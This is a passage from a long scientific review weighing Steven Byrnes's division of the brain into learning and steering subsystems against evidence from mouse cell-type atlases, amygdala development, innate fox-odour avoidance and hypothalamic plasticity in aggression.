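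| Neurons of the hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 73 | 1,404 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and habenula | 10 | 148 |
| Excitatory, serotonin and dopamine neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain | 84 | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 75 | 1,040 |

The pallium is between 4 and 15 times as large as the other major parts of the mouse brain, but its excitatory neurons form fewer than half as many clusters as those of the midbrain and hindbrain. Uneven sampling doesn't explain this, because Yao and colleagues sequenced far more cells from the pallium than elsewhere, which should have helped them find rare types there. They probably also missed some types in the midbrain and hindbrain, where large neurons often break when researchers separate the tissue into single cells.

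A cluster in the pallium typically extends over a wide area, so neighbouring areas share many clusters. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, a cluster often occupies one small nucleus. Yao and colleagues found more clusters in individual cortical areas than in many of these nuclei, so the hypothalamus and brainstem owe part of their variety to having many nuclei with different cells. But some of the variety is local. Zhang and colleagues found more subclasses of neuron among a cell's 50 nearest neighbours in the midbrain, hindbrain and hypothalamus than in other regions.

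Results from primates broadly fit this pattern but are less complete. According to the conference report *RNA regulation in brain function and disease 2022 (NeuroRNA)*, Siletti and colleagues analysed more than 3.3 million cells from over 100 places in three adult brains for the 2023 human atlas and sorted them into 31 broad groups. They called one especially mixed population "splatter neurons". *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain* notes that these neurons are most abundant in the midbrain, thalamus and hindbrain, and least abundant in the telencephalon. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* describes great variety in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but the researchers sampled only small portions of both, so the census can't give a fair count of either.

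### Repeating types and adding types

Chen and Macosko put the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum on the learning side, and the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum on the steering side. They describe the difference between the sides as two scaling laws. If a region has N neurons and T types of neuron, then

T = aN^b

where a is a constant and the exponent b determines how fast the number of types rises with the number of neurons. Chen and Macosko argue that b is below 1 for the learning parts and above 1 for the steering parts.

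The larger the exponent b, the faster the number of types grows with the number of neurons. For illustration, doubling the number of neurons multiplies the number of types by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, if b is 0.2, and by 2^1.2, or about 2.3, if b is 1.2. With a hundred times as many neurons, a region would have about 2.5 times as many types if b is 0.2 and about 250 times as many if b is 1.2.

Chen and Macosko, like Byrnes, think the learning parts use general-purpose learning methods, which would explain why those parts need few cell types. Adding cells of the same types increases what the cortex can store, much as engineers can improve an artificial neural network by enlarging it without rewriting its code. This would help explain how the human cortex grew so much in only about 6 million years. The cells that produce cortical neurons had to multiply more, but few new cell types had to evolve.

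In the steering parts, each inborn behaviour presents its own problem. To swallow, an animal must contract dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinate them with breathing, so that food doesn't enter the airway. A circuit that does this is of little use for controlling thirst. Chen and Macosko therefore expect evolution to add specialised cells for each task. They cite experiments in which activating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch or nausea.

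These experiments are Chen and Macosko's strongest evidence because they connect particular cells with particular drives. But the experiments cover only a few of the thousands of clusters. Chen and Macosko also cite people who felt despair or shame when doctors electrically stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. Electrical current spreads beyond its target, so these reports provide little evidence about individual cell types.

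A high exponent may also have a simpler explanation. Suppose that every nucleus in a region has 10,000 neurons and five cell types found nowhere else. Ten such nuclei contain 100,000 neurons and 50 types, and 20 contain twice as many of both, so b is 1. If all the nuclei shared the same five types, the number of types would stay at five and b would be 0. The exponent therefore partly measures how much the subdivisions of a region share cell types, whatever those cells do. An exponent above 1 would also require the average number of neurons per type to fall as regions got bigger. That fall couldn't continue forever, since a region can't have more types than neurons.

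The comparison is also between regions of the mouse brain. Because the cortex is not an enlarged hypothalamus, comparing the two can't show how either grew. To find that out, researchers would need to count the cell types in the same region of several species, preferably close relatives with brains of very different sizes.

Chen and Macosko apply their idea to AI as well. Large language models improve mainly by getting bigger, as the learning parts do in their account, and developers usually train them on human preferences afterwards. Chen and Macosko suggest that such models may be hard to align with human aims because they lack the many opposing drives that animals have evolved. Their own examples are a reason for caution, because they show that even an elaborate set of inborn drives can lead an animal to do the wrong thing. Caribou time their migration by day length, even though climate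 change has shifted when the plants they eat grow, and people's appetite for rich food leads them to eat too much sugar.

### A computational border

Chen and Macosko acknowledge that their division resembles MacLean's and Hawkins's, but they think the best dividing line is "computational rather than phylogenetic". They argue that the ancestor of all vertebrates had both parts, so their account, like Byrnes's, avoids MacLean's sequence of layers. They also agree with Byrnes that higher motives such as compassion come from inborn drives.

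Yao and colleagues explain much the same pattern by evolutionary age. They suggest that the lower part of the brain, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, is older because it handles survival, and that its cell types have changed little. They think the upper part, including the cortex and cerebellum, diversified faster as animals adapted to new conditions. Chen and Macosko suggest almost the opposite, that selection keeps adding types to the steering parts while the number of types in the learning parts stays about the same.

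An atlas of one species can't settle this disagreement, and neither side's view fits all the comparative evidence. Lampreys have a pallium, so the upper part of the brain is not simply newer. Hypothalamic cells have changed even among fishes, which counts against Yao and colleagues' view. The mammalian neocortex seems to have excitatory cell types that reptiles lack, which is some evidence against Chen and Macosko's view, although the learning parts could have replaced some cell types while keeping a similar number of them.

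The two teams also describe the deep regions differently. Chen and Macosko call the cell types there "highly discrete". Yao and colleagues found that clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain differ from one another in fewer genes than clusters in the pallium, thalamus and cerebellum do. A difference in a few genes can still matter a great deal, for example if those genes determine which hormone a cell responds to. But a large number of clusters is weaker evidence of specialised circuits if many of them differ only slightly.

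Byrnes contributed to *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, so the preprint is not independent confirmation of his theory. In the acknowledgements, Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring the concept of the two subsystems and for helping during the writing, and Marblestone for helpful conversations. Their interpretation of the cell counts depends on Byrnes's ideas, though the counts themselves don't. Preprints.org posted the paper on 10 February 2026 without peer review, and Sciety, a website that collects reviews of preprints, showed no discussion of it that month.

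### How many types are there?

The number of types in an atlas depends on when the researchers stop dividing the clusters. Langlieb and colleagues kept dividing a group as long as at least three marker genes separated the parts. If they had required more markers, they would have found fewer types. *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy* describes how the count for one family of inhibitory neurons in the cortex rose from three types in an early study to six in a later one. The count then kept rising, often doubling or tripling from one study to the next, as researchers sequenced more cells and sampled more of the cortex.

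This uncertainty doesn't necessarily affect the scaling exponent, b. If a looser rule doubled the number of types in every region, a would double and b would stay the same. The exponent changes only if the method divides some regions more finely than others, and there are signs of this in the table. The excitatory, serotonin and dopamine neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain together have 2.2 times as many subclasses as the excitatory neurons of the pallium, but 2.8 times as many clusters.

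French, Suresh and Gillis (2025), in *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain*, tested whether the atlases by Yao's and Langlieb's teams agree. They found 2,009 pairs of clusters, one from each atlas, that were each other's best match. These pairs cover only about two in five of the clusters in each atlas. Agreement was best in the cerebellum and worst in the hypothalamus. When they compared the atlases with smaller sets of mouse data, 71 per cent of cells from the cerebellum but only 21 per cent of cells from the hypothalamus belonged to clusters that matched one of these pairs.

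That is a problem for Chen and Macosko, because their argument depends especially on the types being real in regions such as the hypothalamus. French and colleagues warn that many small clusters may come from technical errors or chance differences in gene activity. But the two atlases rank regions by number of clusters in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. Inhibitory neurons from the midbrain, pons and medulla were also more likely than average to have a match. The extra variety in the brainstem is therefore probably real, even if the exact number of types is wrong.

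Gene activity is only one way to sort neurons. *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* (Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues, 2026) combines it with the cells' shapes and electrical behaviour. If the cells in two clusters defined by gene activity had the same shape, connections and firing pattern, they might do the same job, and counting them as two types would exaggerate the variety that matters for behaviour.

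### Genes that record a cell's position

Even if all the clusters are real, they may not exist to support inborn behaviour. Yao and colleagues found that transcription factor genes distinguish cell types especially well. Using 534 of them, they assigned cells to the right subclass with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 98 per cent for all 8,460 marker genes and 75 per cent for 534 marker genes chosen at random.

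Many transcription factors help lay out the embryo. The *Hox* genes, for instance, mark positions along the body from front to back, and some are still active in neurons of the adult medulla. A neuron there could have a distinctive pattern of gene activity because of where it formed, whatever it does in the adult. If the brainstem grows from many small patches of tissue and its cells keep traces of their origin, researchers would find many clusters even if several did the same job.

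A cell's ancestry may also affect its gene activity. Neuroscience News describes a 2026 model by Kerstjens and colleagues in which ancestry and chemical signals together indicate a cell's position in the developing brain. If cells that share recent ancestors stay near one another, neighboring cells could have similar gene activity simply because they are related.

Both explanations could be partly right. An embryo has to put the cells for thirst and breathing in the right places, and evolution could have used existing differences in position to build new circuits. Researchers could help separate the explanations by silencing neighbouring clusters one at a time. If each affected a different behaviour, that would support Chen and Macosko. If neighbouring clusters were interchangeable, much of the variety would be a by-product of development.

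Some cell types may not be fully specified before experience begins. Dueweke, writing for the Allen Institute, describes a study that followed more than 770,000 cells from the mouse visual cortex through development. New types kept forming after birth, especially around the time the eyes open. Seeing may help shape these types, although a genetic timetable could produce the same pattern. If experience does contribute, the number of types in a region does not measure only what genes specify there.

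### Awkward cases

The retina fits only part of Chen and Macosko's argument. It contains dozens of cell types, many with a specific task, arranged in precise circuits. This led researchers to expect great variety in the cortex too, and the neuroscientist Richard Masland estimated that the cortex might have as many as 1,000 types. The retina supports the idea that inborn circuits with specialised tasks use many cell types. But it doesn't supply hunger, fear or reward, so having many cell types doesn't show that a circuit is for steering. The retina also repeats similar small circuits across its surface, as the cortex does, which shows that repeated circuits can contain many cell types.

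The thalamus poses the opposite problem. Its excitatory neurons and those of the habenula together form only 148 clusters, so by this measure it looks like a learning part. Yet Byrnes removed it from his list of parts that learn from scratch. Chen and Macosko leave it out of both their lists and name it, along with the hypothalamus, among the regions with the most types, whereas Yao and colleagues group it with the regions that have few. A region that passes on different kinds of signal through similar circuits might need few types whether or not it learns much.

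The amygdala is the hardest case for Byrnes's own version, because he puts it on the learning side. The atlas by Yao and colleagues groups neurons from the striatum-like part of the amygdala with those of the hypothalamus, in one of the most varied sets in the brain. Either this part of the amygdala belongs on the steering side, or a learning part can have as many cell types as a steering part.

Having many cell types doesn't prevent a region from learning, because learning depends on how the connections between cells change. Even the hypothalamus changes with experience. A region with few types could still start with useful circuits if genes guided the fibres of one cell type to different targets in different places. To find out whether the amygdala or the cortex learns from scratch, researchers would have to test what its circuits can do before the animal has had a chance to learn.

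## Do development and plasticity respect the line between learning and steering?

Mice that had never met a fox avoided a chemical from fox secretions, and their avoidance depended on a part of the amygdala that Byrnes puts on the learning side. This comes close to testing what that part can do before an animal has had a chance to learn. The result counts against his model, but how much depends partly on what the amygdala is, because the name covers several groups of cells with different origins.

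### The amygdala's mixed origins

Anatomists usually divide the mammalian amygdala into a deep group of nuclei, the basolateral amygdala, and a group nearer the surface that includes the cortical, medial and central nuclei. The basolateral and cortical nuclei grow mostly from the pallium, while the central nucleus grows from the subpallium and resembles the striatum. Byrnes therefore counts one part of the amygdala as cortex and the other as striatum, and puts both on the learning side.

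The basolateral amygdala fits this best. James, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *The proto-cortical amygdala* that it works as an early form of neocortex. Its main neurons resemble those in the deep layers of the neocortex, it exchanges signals with the prefrontal cortex, and it is central to learning what is dangerous. Anatomists generally agree that it comes from the pallium but disagree about which strip. Recent models place it in the ventral pallium, while a single-cell study suggests that the dorsal pallium, the source of the neocortex, also contributes cells.

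This evidence doesn't show that the amygdala is an "early form" of cortex. In living mammals the two structures develop side by side from related tissue, so they could resemble each other even if the amygdala was never a stage in the evolution of the cortex. James and colleagues also describe the amygdala as the source of quick, instinctive reactions that the cortex then controls. If some of those reactions need no learning, that would support putting the amygdala on the steering side, so their review contains arguments for both the learning and steering labels.

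The medial amygdala is harder to place. In 2021 Loreta Medina's group at the University of Lleida in Spain described a strip of tissue between the telencephalon and the hypothalamus in mouse embryos. Its cells express both *Foxg1*, a gene typical of the young telencephalon, and *Otp*, which is active in the neighbouring hypothalamus. The strip produces the vast majority of the excitatory neurons in the medial extended amygdala, which consists of the medial amygdala and part of the nearby bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST). Metwalli, Abellán and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct Subdivisions in the Transition Between Telencephalon and Hypothalamus*, found the same strip in chickens and a lizard, so it probably dates back at least to the first amniotes. No one knows whether sharks have it because, according to *Developmental genoarchitectonics as a key tool to interpret the mature anatomy*,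 researchers have not mapped the two genes in shark embryos of the same age.

*Precise Mapping of Otp Expressing Cells Across Different Pallial Regions Throughout Ontogenesis* describes where the cells go, using mice whose *Otp* cells glow green. From about the twelfth day of development, some of these cells left the strip for the pallial part of the amygdala, and others moved towards the septum and the cingulate cortex. In *Development of catecholaminergic neurons of Otp-lineage in the medial extended amygdala*, Morales, Desfilis and Medina (2025) report that a few of the cells in the medial extended amygdala that make dopamine or related transmitters have the same ancestry.

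Anatomists interpret the migration differently. *Sim1-expressing cells illuminate the origin and course of migration* describes a stream of *Otp* cells running from the hypothalamus itself into the medial amygdala, with no separate zone in between. Under either interpretation, most of the excitatory neurons in the medial amygdala come from neither the pallium nor the striatum, so Byrnes's reason for putting the amygdala on the learning side doesn't apply to them.

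That doesn't make them steering cells, because where a cell comes from can't show whether it learns. Most of the cortex's inhibitory neurons also migrate in from elsewhere, and on Cisek's disputed map the whole telencephalon grew out of a hypothalamic segment. But Byrnes would need a separate argument for the medial amygdala. He doesn't have one, and using a single label for the whole amygdala hides that.

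The BNST and the septum raise the same problem. The BNST is a cluster of small nuclei near the front of the hypothalamus. The anatomist Larry Swanson classes it as pallidum, and Byrnes follows Swanson's division of the telencephalon. Byrnes assigns part of the pallidum to steering and leaves the rest undecided. He mentions that anatomists dispute where the extended amygdala belongs, but sets the question aside. He counts the lateral septum as striatum because he thinks the lateral septum and the rest of the striatum share an embryonic origin and a distinctive type of inhibitory neuron.

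| Structure | Main source of its neurons | Byrnes's label |
|---|---|---|
| Basolateral amygdala | Pallium | Learning, as cortex |
| Cortical amygdala | Pallium | Learning, as cortex |
| Central amygdala | Subpallium | Learning, as striatum |
| Medial amygdala | Mixed, including the strip beside the hypothalamus | Learning, with no argument that covers all its cells |
| BNST | Subpallium, with some cells from the same strip | Unclear |
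| Lateral septum | Subpallium | Learning, as striatum |

### The smell of a fox

The cortical amygdala lies on the underside of the brain and receives signals directly from the olfactory bulb, the brain's first relay for smell. Root, Denny and colleagues (2014), in *The participation of cortical amygdala in innate, odor-driven behavior*, tested whether mice need it for unlearned reactions to odours. They put each mouse in a dark chamber, let an odour into one quarter of it, and calculated a score:

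score = (P − 25) / 0.25

Here P is the percentage of time that the mouse spent in the scented quarter. A mouse that ignores the odour spends 25 per cent of its time there and scores 0. One that never enters scores −100, and one that spends half its time there scores 100. Most odours scored close to 0. The fox chemical, TMT, scored −83, which means that the mice spent about 4 per cent of their time in the scented quarter. A component of rose oil scored 49, which means that they spent about 37 per cent of their time there.

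The researchers then gave cells in the olfactory bulb a protein that silences them when yellow light falls on it. Shining the light through a fibre above the cortical amygdala blocked the bulb's signals to that region but left the bulb's other connections working. In 11 mice, this changed the average score for the fox odour from −65 to −8, and avoidance returned when the light was off. Attraction to the rose odour also disappeared, with the score falling from 48 to −8. Silencing the cortical amygdala's own cells also weakened avoidance of the fox odour, changing the score from −70 to −15.

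Blocking the olfactory bulb's signals to the piriform cortex, the largest smell area, made no clear difference. Root and colleagues warn that the light used to block the signals may not have reached enough of this large region.

In another experiment, they tagged the cells that were active while a mouse smelled an odour, so that blue light could switch the same cells on weeks later. With no odour in the chamber, mice avoided the quarter where the light switched on cells tagged with a fox odour (−49) and preferred the quarter where it switched on cells tagged with a rose odour (42). Switching on cells tagged with a neutral odour had no effect. Only about 4 per cent of the cells tagged with the rose odour also responded to the fox odour.

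The tagging experiment is weaker evidence of innateness than it looks, because the researchers had to expose each mouse to the odour for two 15-minute periods to tag the cells. If some other pathway had signalled that the smell was bad, the tagged cells could have acquired that association then. This explanation is less likely because Root and colleagues found that mice could be exposed to the same odour on at least five days without showing signs of learning about it.

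The follow-up study *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits* (Howe, Chan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by activating cells according to their location. Stimulating the front of the region made mice stay away, and stimulating the rear attracted them. The front cells act mainly through the medial amygdala and the rear cells through the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. Both targets are also on Byrnes's learning side.

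### Why this part of the pallium could be different

Byrnes's argument that genes can't attach an inborn reaction to cortical cells seems right for the piriform cortex. Fibres from each relay site in the olfactory bulb spread across it without any obvious order, so a given smell activates a scattered set of cells. Root and colleagues cite work in which activating an arbitrary set of piriform cells could produce either attraction or avoidance, but only after training. This is close to what Byrnes means by learning from scratch.

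In the cortical amygdala, fibres from each relay site end in roughly the same place in every mouse, so genes could connect that place to a circuit for avoidance. Byrnes's argument therefore holds where the wiring is disordered, but the wiring in the cortical amygdala, which is part of the pallium, is ordered.

Recordings complicate this account. Iurilli and Datta compared the two regions in *Population Coding in an Innately Relevant Olfactory Area* (2017). *Labeled as Innate, but Not Innately Labeled* (2017), a commentary on their work, calls it unexpected that cells in the cortical amygdala showed no preference for good or bad smells as such. Howe and colleagues also found that the cells' activity identified an odour but not whether it was good or bad. If these cells respond much like those in an ordinary sensory area, the inborn part may be where they send their signals.

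Byrnes acknowledges this difficulty in his 2023 post *I'm confused about innate smell neuroanatomy*. He says that his model requires a path from the nose to the hypothalamus or brainstem that avoids the amygdala and the whole cortex, and asks readers to help him find one. He has since pointed to the necklace glomeruli, a little-known set of relay sites in the olfactory bulb, as a possible answer.

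Some evidence suggests that smells can affect behaviour by more than one route. *Developmental regulation of olfactory circuit formation in mice* describes an experiment in which activating the relay site for a single smell receptor made mice freeze but not move away. Doing so did not activate a neighbouring part of the cortical amygdala that researchers associate with aversion. Mice without this receptor froze less in response to fox odour but still disliked it.

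But finding a second route wouldn't explain why blocking the first one abolishes avoidance. Byrnes could answer that the second route provides a teaching signal that the fox odour is bad, and that the cortical amygdala quickly learns from it to drive the avoidance. In that case, the cortical amygdala should not contribute to avoidance during the first moments of a mouse's first encounter with the odour. The published scores can't test this, because Root and colleagues left out the first two minutes after the odour arrived.

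He could also attribute the inborn reaction to the cells that migrate in from beside the hypothalamus. This seems unlikely, because only a few of those cells reach the rear part of the cortical amygdala, and they settle mainly towards its inner side, while the light in the 2014 experiments was aimed at the outer side.

### Winning fights

The problem on the steering side is that supposedly inborn circuits change with experience. A male mouse that keeps winning fights becomes more aggressive, an effect researchers call aggression training. In *Experience-dependent plasticity in an innate social behavior is mediated by hypothalamic LTP*, Stagkourakis, Spigolon and colleagues (2020) looked for the change in the ventromedial hypothalamus, which contains cells that drive attack.

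They let male mice win a series of encounters over several days and then measured the synapses on these cells. Synapses from one source, at the rear of the amygdala, had strengthened through long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting change that neuroscientists have mostly studied as a basis for memory in the hippocampus and cortex. The researchers then used light to alter the same synapses in living mice. Strengthening them increased the effect of winning on aggression, and weakening them reduced it.

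The mice all came from an inbred strain and were genetically almost identical, but about a quarter of them did not become more aggressive. These mice had less testosterone, and their synapses had not strengthened. When the researchers gave them testosterone, training changed both their behaviour and their synapses.

This is good evidence that experience changes the hypothalamus and that the change affects behaviour. That change is probably only part of the explanation, since Caltech's *How Aggression Leads to More Aggression* predicts that training alters several places in the brain. *Potentiation of divergent medial amygdala pathways* reports two such changes. After a mouse attacks, the medial amygdala's connections to the hypothalamus and the BNST both grow stronger. The connection to the hypothalamus affects how long attacks last, and the one to the BNST affects how often they happen.

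The synapses that Stagkourakis and colleagues studied also lie on the border between Byrnes's two subsystems, because they connect sending cells in the amygdala to receiving cells in the hypothalamus. The paper's supplement suggests that both the sending and receiving sides change. Byrnes reasonably calls this a hypothalamic circuit, but someone could equally describe it as the output of a learning part growing stronger.

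### Changing a setting or learning content

Byrnes has an answer to this kind of plasticity, as do Chen and Macosko, and all three cite the aggression study. Byrnes describes the circuit as a counter of victories, not a learning system. Chen and Macosko make the same distinction, and they classify the effects of puberty, body fat and dominance on an animal's inborn drives as adjustments to settings rather than learning.

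Whether a synaptic change counts as learning or as an adjustment to steering depends on how many values can change independently. If a thousand synapses all strengthen by the same proportion, together they store one number, such as how aggressive a mouse should be. If each can change separately, they could store a thousand numbers, enough to record which rivals the mouse has beaten and where. The number of synapses that change therefore can't settle the question. Neither can the type of change, because, as Byrnes himself points out, the same chemical process can serve either purpose.

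By this standard, the aggression study fits a setting fairly well. Training made the mice more aggressive, testosterone affected whether the training worked, and the result can be explained without the synapses storing details of particular fights. But the researchers weren't trying to count independent values, so the study doesn't show that there is only one.

Other experiments are harder to explain as a change of setting. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* reviews recordings from the same part of the hypothalamus. In male mice with no social experience, the cells responded to males and females in largely overlapping patterns. After brief sexual experience, the patterns separated, at about the time the mice began to mount females and fight males. In another experiment, mice learned to poke their noses into a port to get a chance to attack. The cells hardly responded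 to the poking at first, but once the mice had learned what it did, the cells became active before, during and after each poke.

No gene could have prepared a mouse for a nose port, so the brain must have learned the connection between the port and fighting. That learning may have happened outside the hypothalamus. In Byrnes's model, predictors on the learning side send the steering side a signal that a fight is likely, and hypothalamic cells would then respond to the port because their inputs had changed. Recording from the cells can't distinguish this from learning in the hypothalamus.

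Researchers could distinguish the two by blocking synaptic change only in these hypothalamic cells and then training mice on several cues, some of which lead to a fight. If the mice still learned which cues predicted a fight but winning no longer made them more aggressive, Byrnes's account would look right. If they could not learn the cues, the hypothalamus would be storing learned content, and the division between settings and content would no longer match his border between the learning and steering parts.

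### When can a part change sides?

Byrnes allows for exceptions. He says some small nucleus on the learning side may turn out to control a useful behaviour without learning it first. He suggests the olfactory bulb might be another kind of exception, because it develops as part of the cortex but may work more like the thalamus. He has already taken the thalamus and pallidum off his list, and he thinks where some pallidal areas belong depends on where one decides a learning circuit begins and ends. He could easily move the cortical amygdala to the steering side next.

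Revising a classification is reasonable when the evidence supports it. When biologists reclassified whales from fish to mammals, the category of mammals became more useful, because whales' lungs, milk and skeletons all fit it. The border between the learning and steering subsystems could be improved in the same way. Since the amygdala contains cells from several sources, it would make sense to draw the border between groups of cells instead of around the whole structure.

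If a part were moved from the learning side to the steering side only because it turned out to do something inborn, "the learning parts have no inborn functions" would be true whatever anyone discovered. The same problem would arise if every hypothalamic circuit that learned something complicated were reclassified as a learning part. The model would still be a convenient way to label brain tissue, but no finding about the brain could show it to be wrong.

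To avoid this, Byrnes would need a reason for moving the cortical amygdala that also applies to parts nobody has tested yet. Its orderly input from the olfactory bulb is a candidate. He could propose that pallial areas learn from scratch only where fibres arrive in a locally random arrangement, and then predict which other areas have inborn functions. This would be risky for him, because the visual cortex also receives an orderly map. The commenter on his post pointed out that cells in the visual cortex already responded to edges at particular angles in animals whose eyelids researchers had kept shut since before their eyes would normally first open.

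Byrnes can answer that the eyes produce waves of activity before they open, and that the cortex might learn from these, just as a fetus might learn from sounds and its own movements. That is plausible, but if so, raising an animal in the dark or testing it on the day it is born can't settle the question. The newborn evidence he likes best can't settle it either. He cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the human cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. This fits his model, but as with the lamprey pallium, there is another possible explanation, which is that the circuits are inborn and mature late.

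A stronger test would prevent a pallial area from learning. Researchers could breed mice in which the area's cells can't strengthen or weaken their synapses in response to activity, from before the first sensory fibres arrive. They could then present a stimulus such as the fox odour for the first time and silence the area in half the animals. If the area still drove the right reaction despite never having been able to learn, that would show that it doesn't learn from scratch.

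A failure would be harder to interpret, because some of the molecules involved in learning also help fibres find their targets, and blocking them could damage an inborn circuit. A success would be fairly clear evidence against Byrnes. He could treat a success in the cortical amygdala alone as one of his minor exceptions. If several areas of the neocortex passed the same test, his central claim would be false, and he couldn't save it by reassigning them to the steering part, since the neocortex is most of what he says learns from scratch.

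### Circuits that cross the line

Medina has also argued for a broader alternative, with the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa and others. In papers from 2019 and 2022, they proposed that complex behaviour comes from large circuits running through the cortex, basal ganglia, amygdala, hypothalamus and brainstem. Signals travel through these circuits in both directions, and the same region can contribute to different behaviours depending on what it is working with. Pessoa and Medina, like Cisek, think that words such as "emotion" and "cognition" are a poor guide to how the brain is organised. They think the many connections in the brains of birds and mammals let these animals combine information flexibly and cope with changing surroundings.

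Aggression would be hard to assign to any one brain area, or to just one of Byrnes's subsystems. *Translational models of adaptive and excessive fighting* lists the medial amygdala, BNST, lateral septum and several parts of the hypothalamus among the areas that produce attacks. A sense organ in the nose detects chemicals from a rival and signals this circuit, and activity then spreads to the cortex and brainstem. Experience changes the circuit in more than one place.

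In Byrnes's account, the learning and steering subsystems work together. He divides them by how they become useful, while Pessoa and Medina describe how the parts of the brain work together once they are useful. A single circuit can contain some parts that learn from scratch and others that don't. Much of Pessoa and Medina's account could therefore describe how Byrnes's two subsystems interact.

Smell provides an example of such interaction. *The Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Learned Modulation of Innate Olfactory Behavior* reports experiments in which mice learned to change their inborn reaction to an odour, with water as the reward. By silencing the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps animals judge what things are worth, the researchers found that the mice needed it for this learned change. Pessoa and Medina would expect the cortex to take part in a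 reaction like this, and so would Byrnes.

The two accounts do conflict over what passes between the learning and steering sides. In Byrnes's model, the steering side receives simple predictions, such as "a fight is likely", and not the cortex's learned concepts. Pessoa and Medina describe dense connections in both directions, which suggests a much richer exchange. Suppose a mouse learns that one rival is dangerous and another is harmless. If the cells projecting to the hypothalamus signalled only how likely a fight was, that would support Byrnes. If they also signalled which rival was present, and hypothalamic cells used this to choose a response, his account of the exchange would be wrong, even if the cortex had learned to recognise both rivals from scratch.
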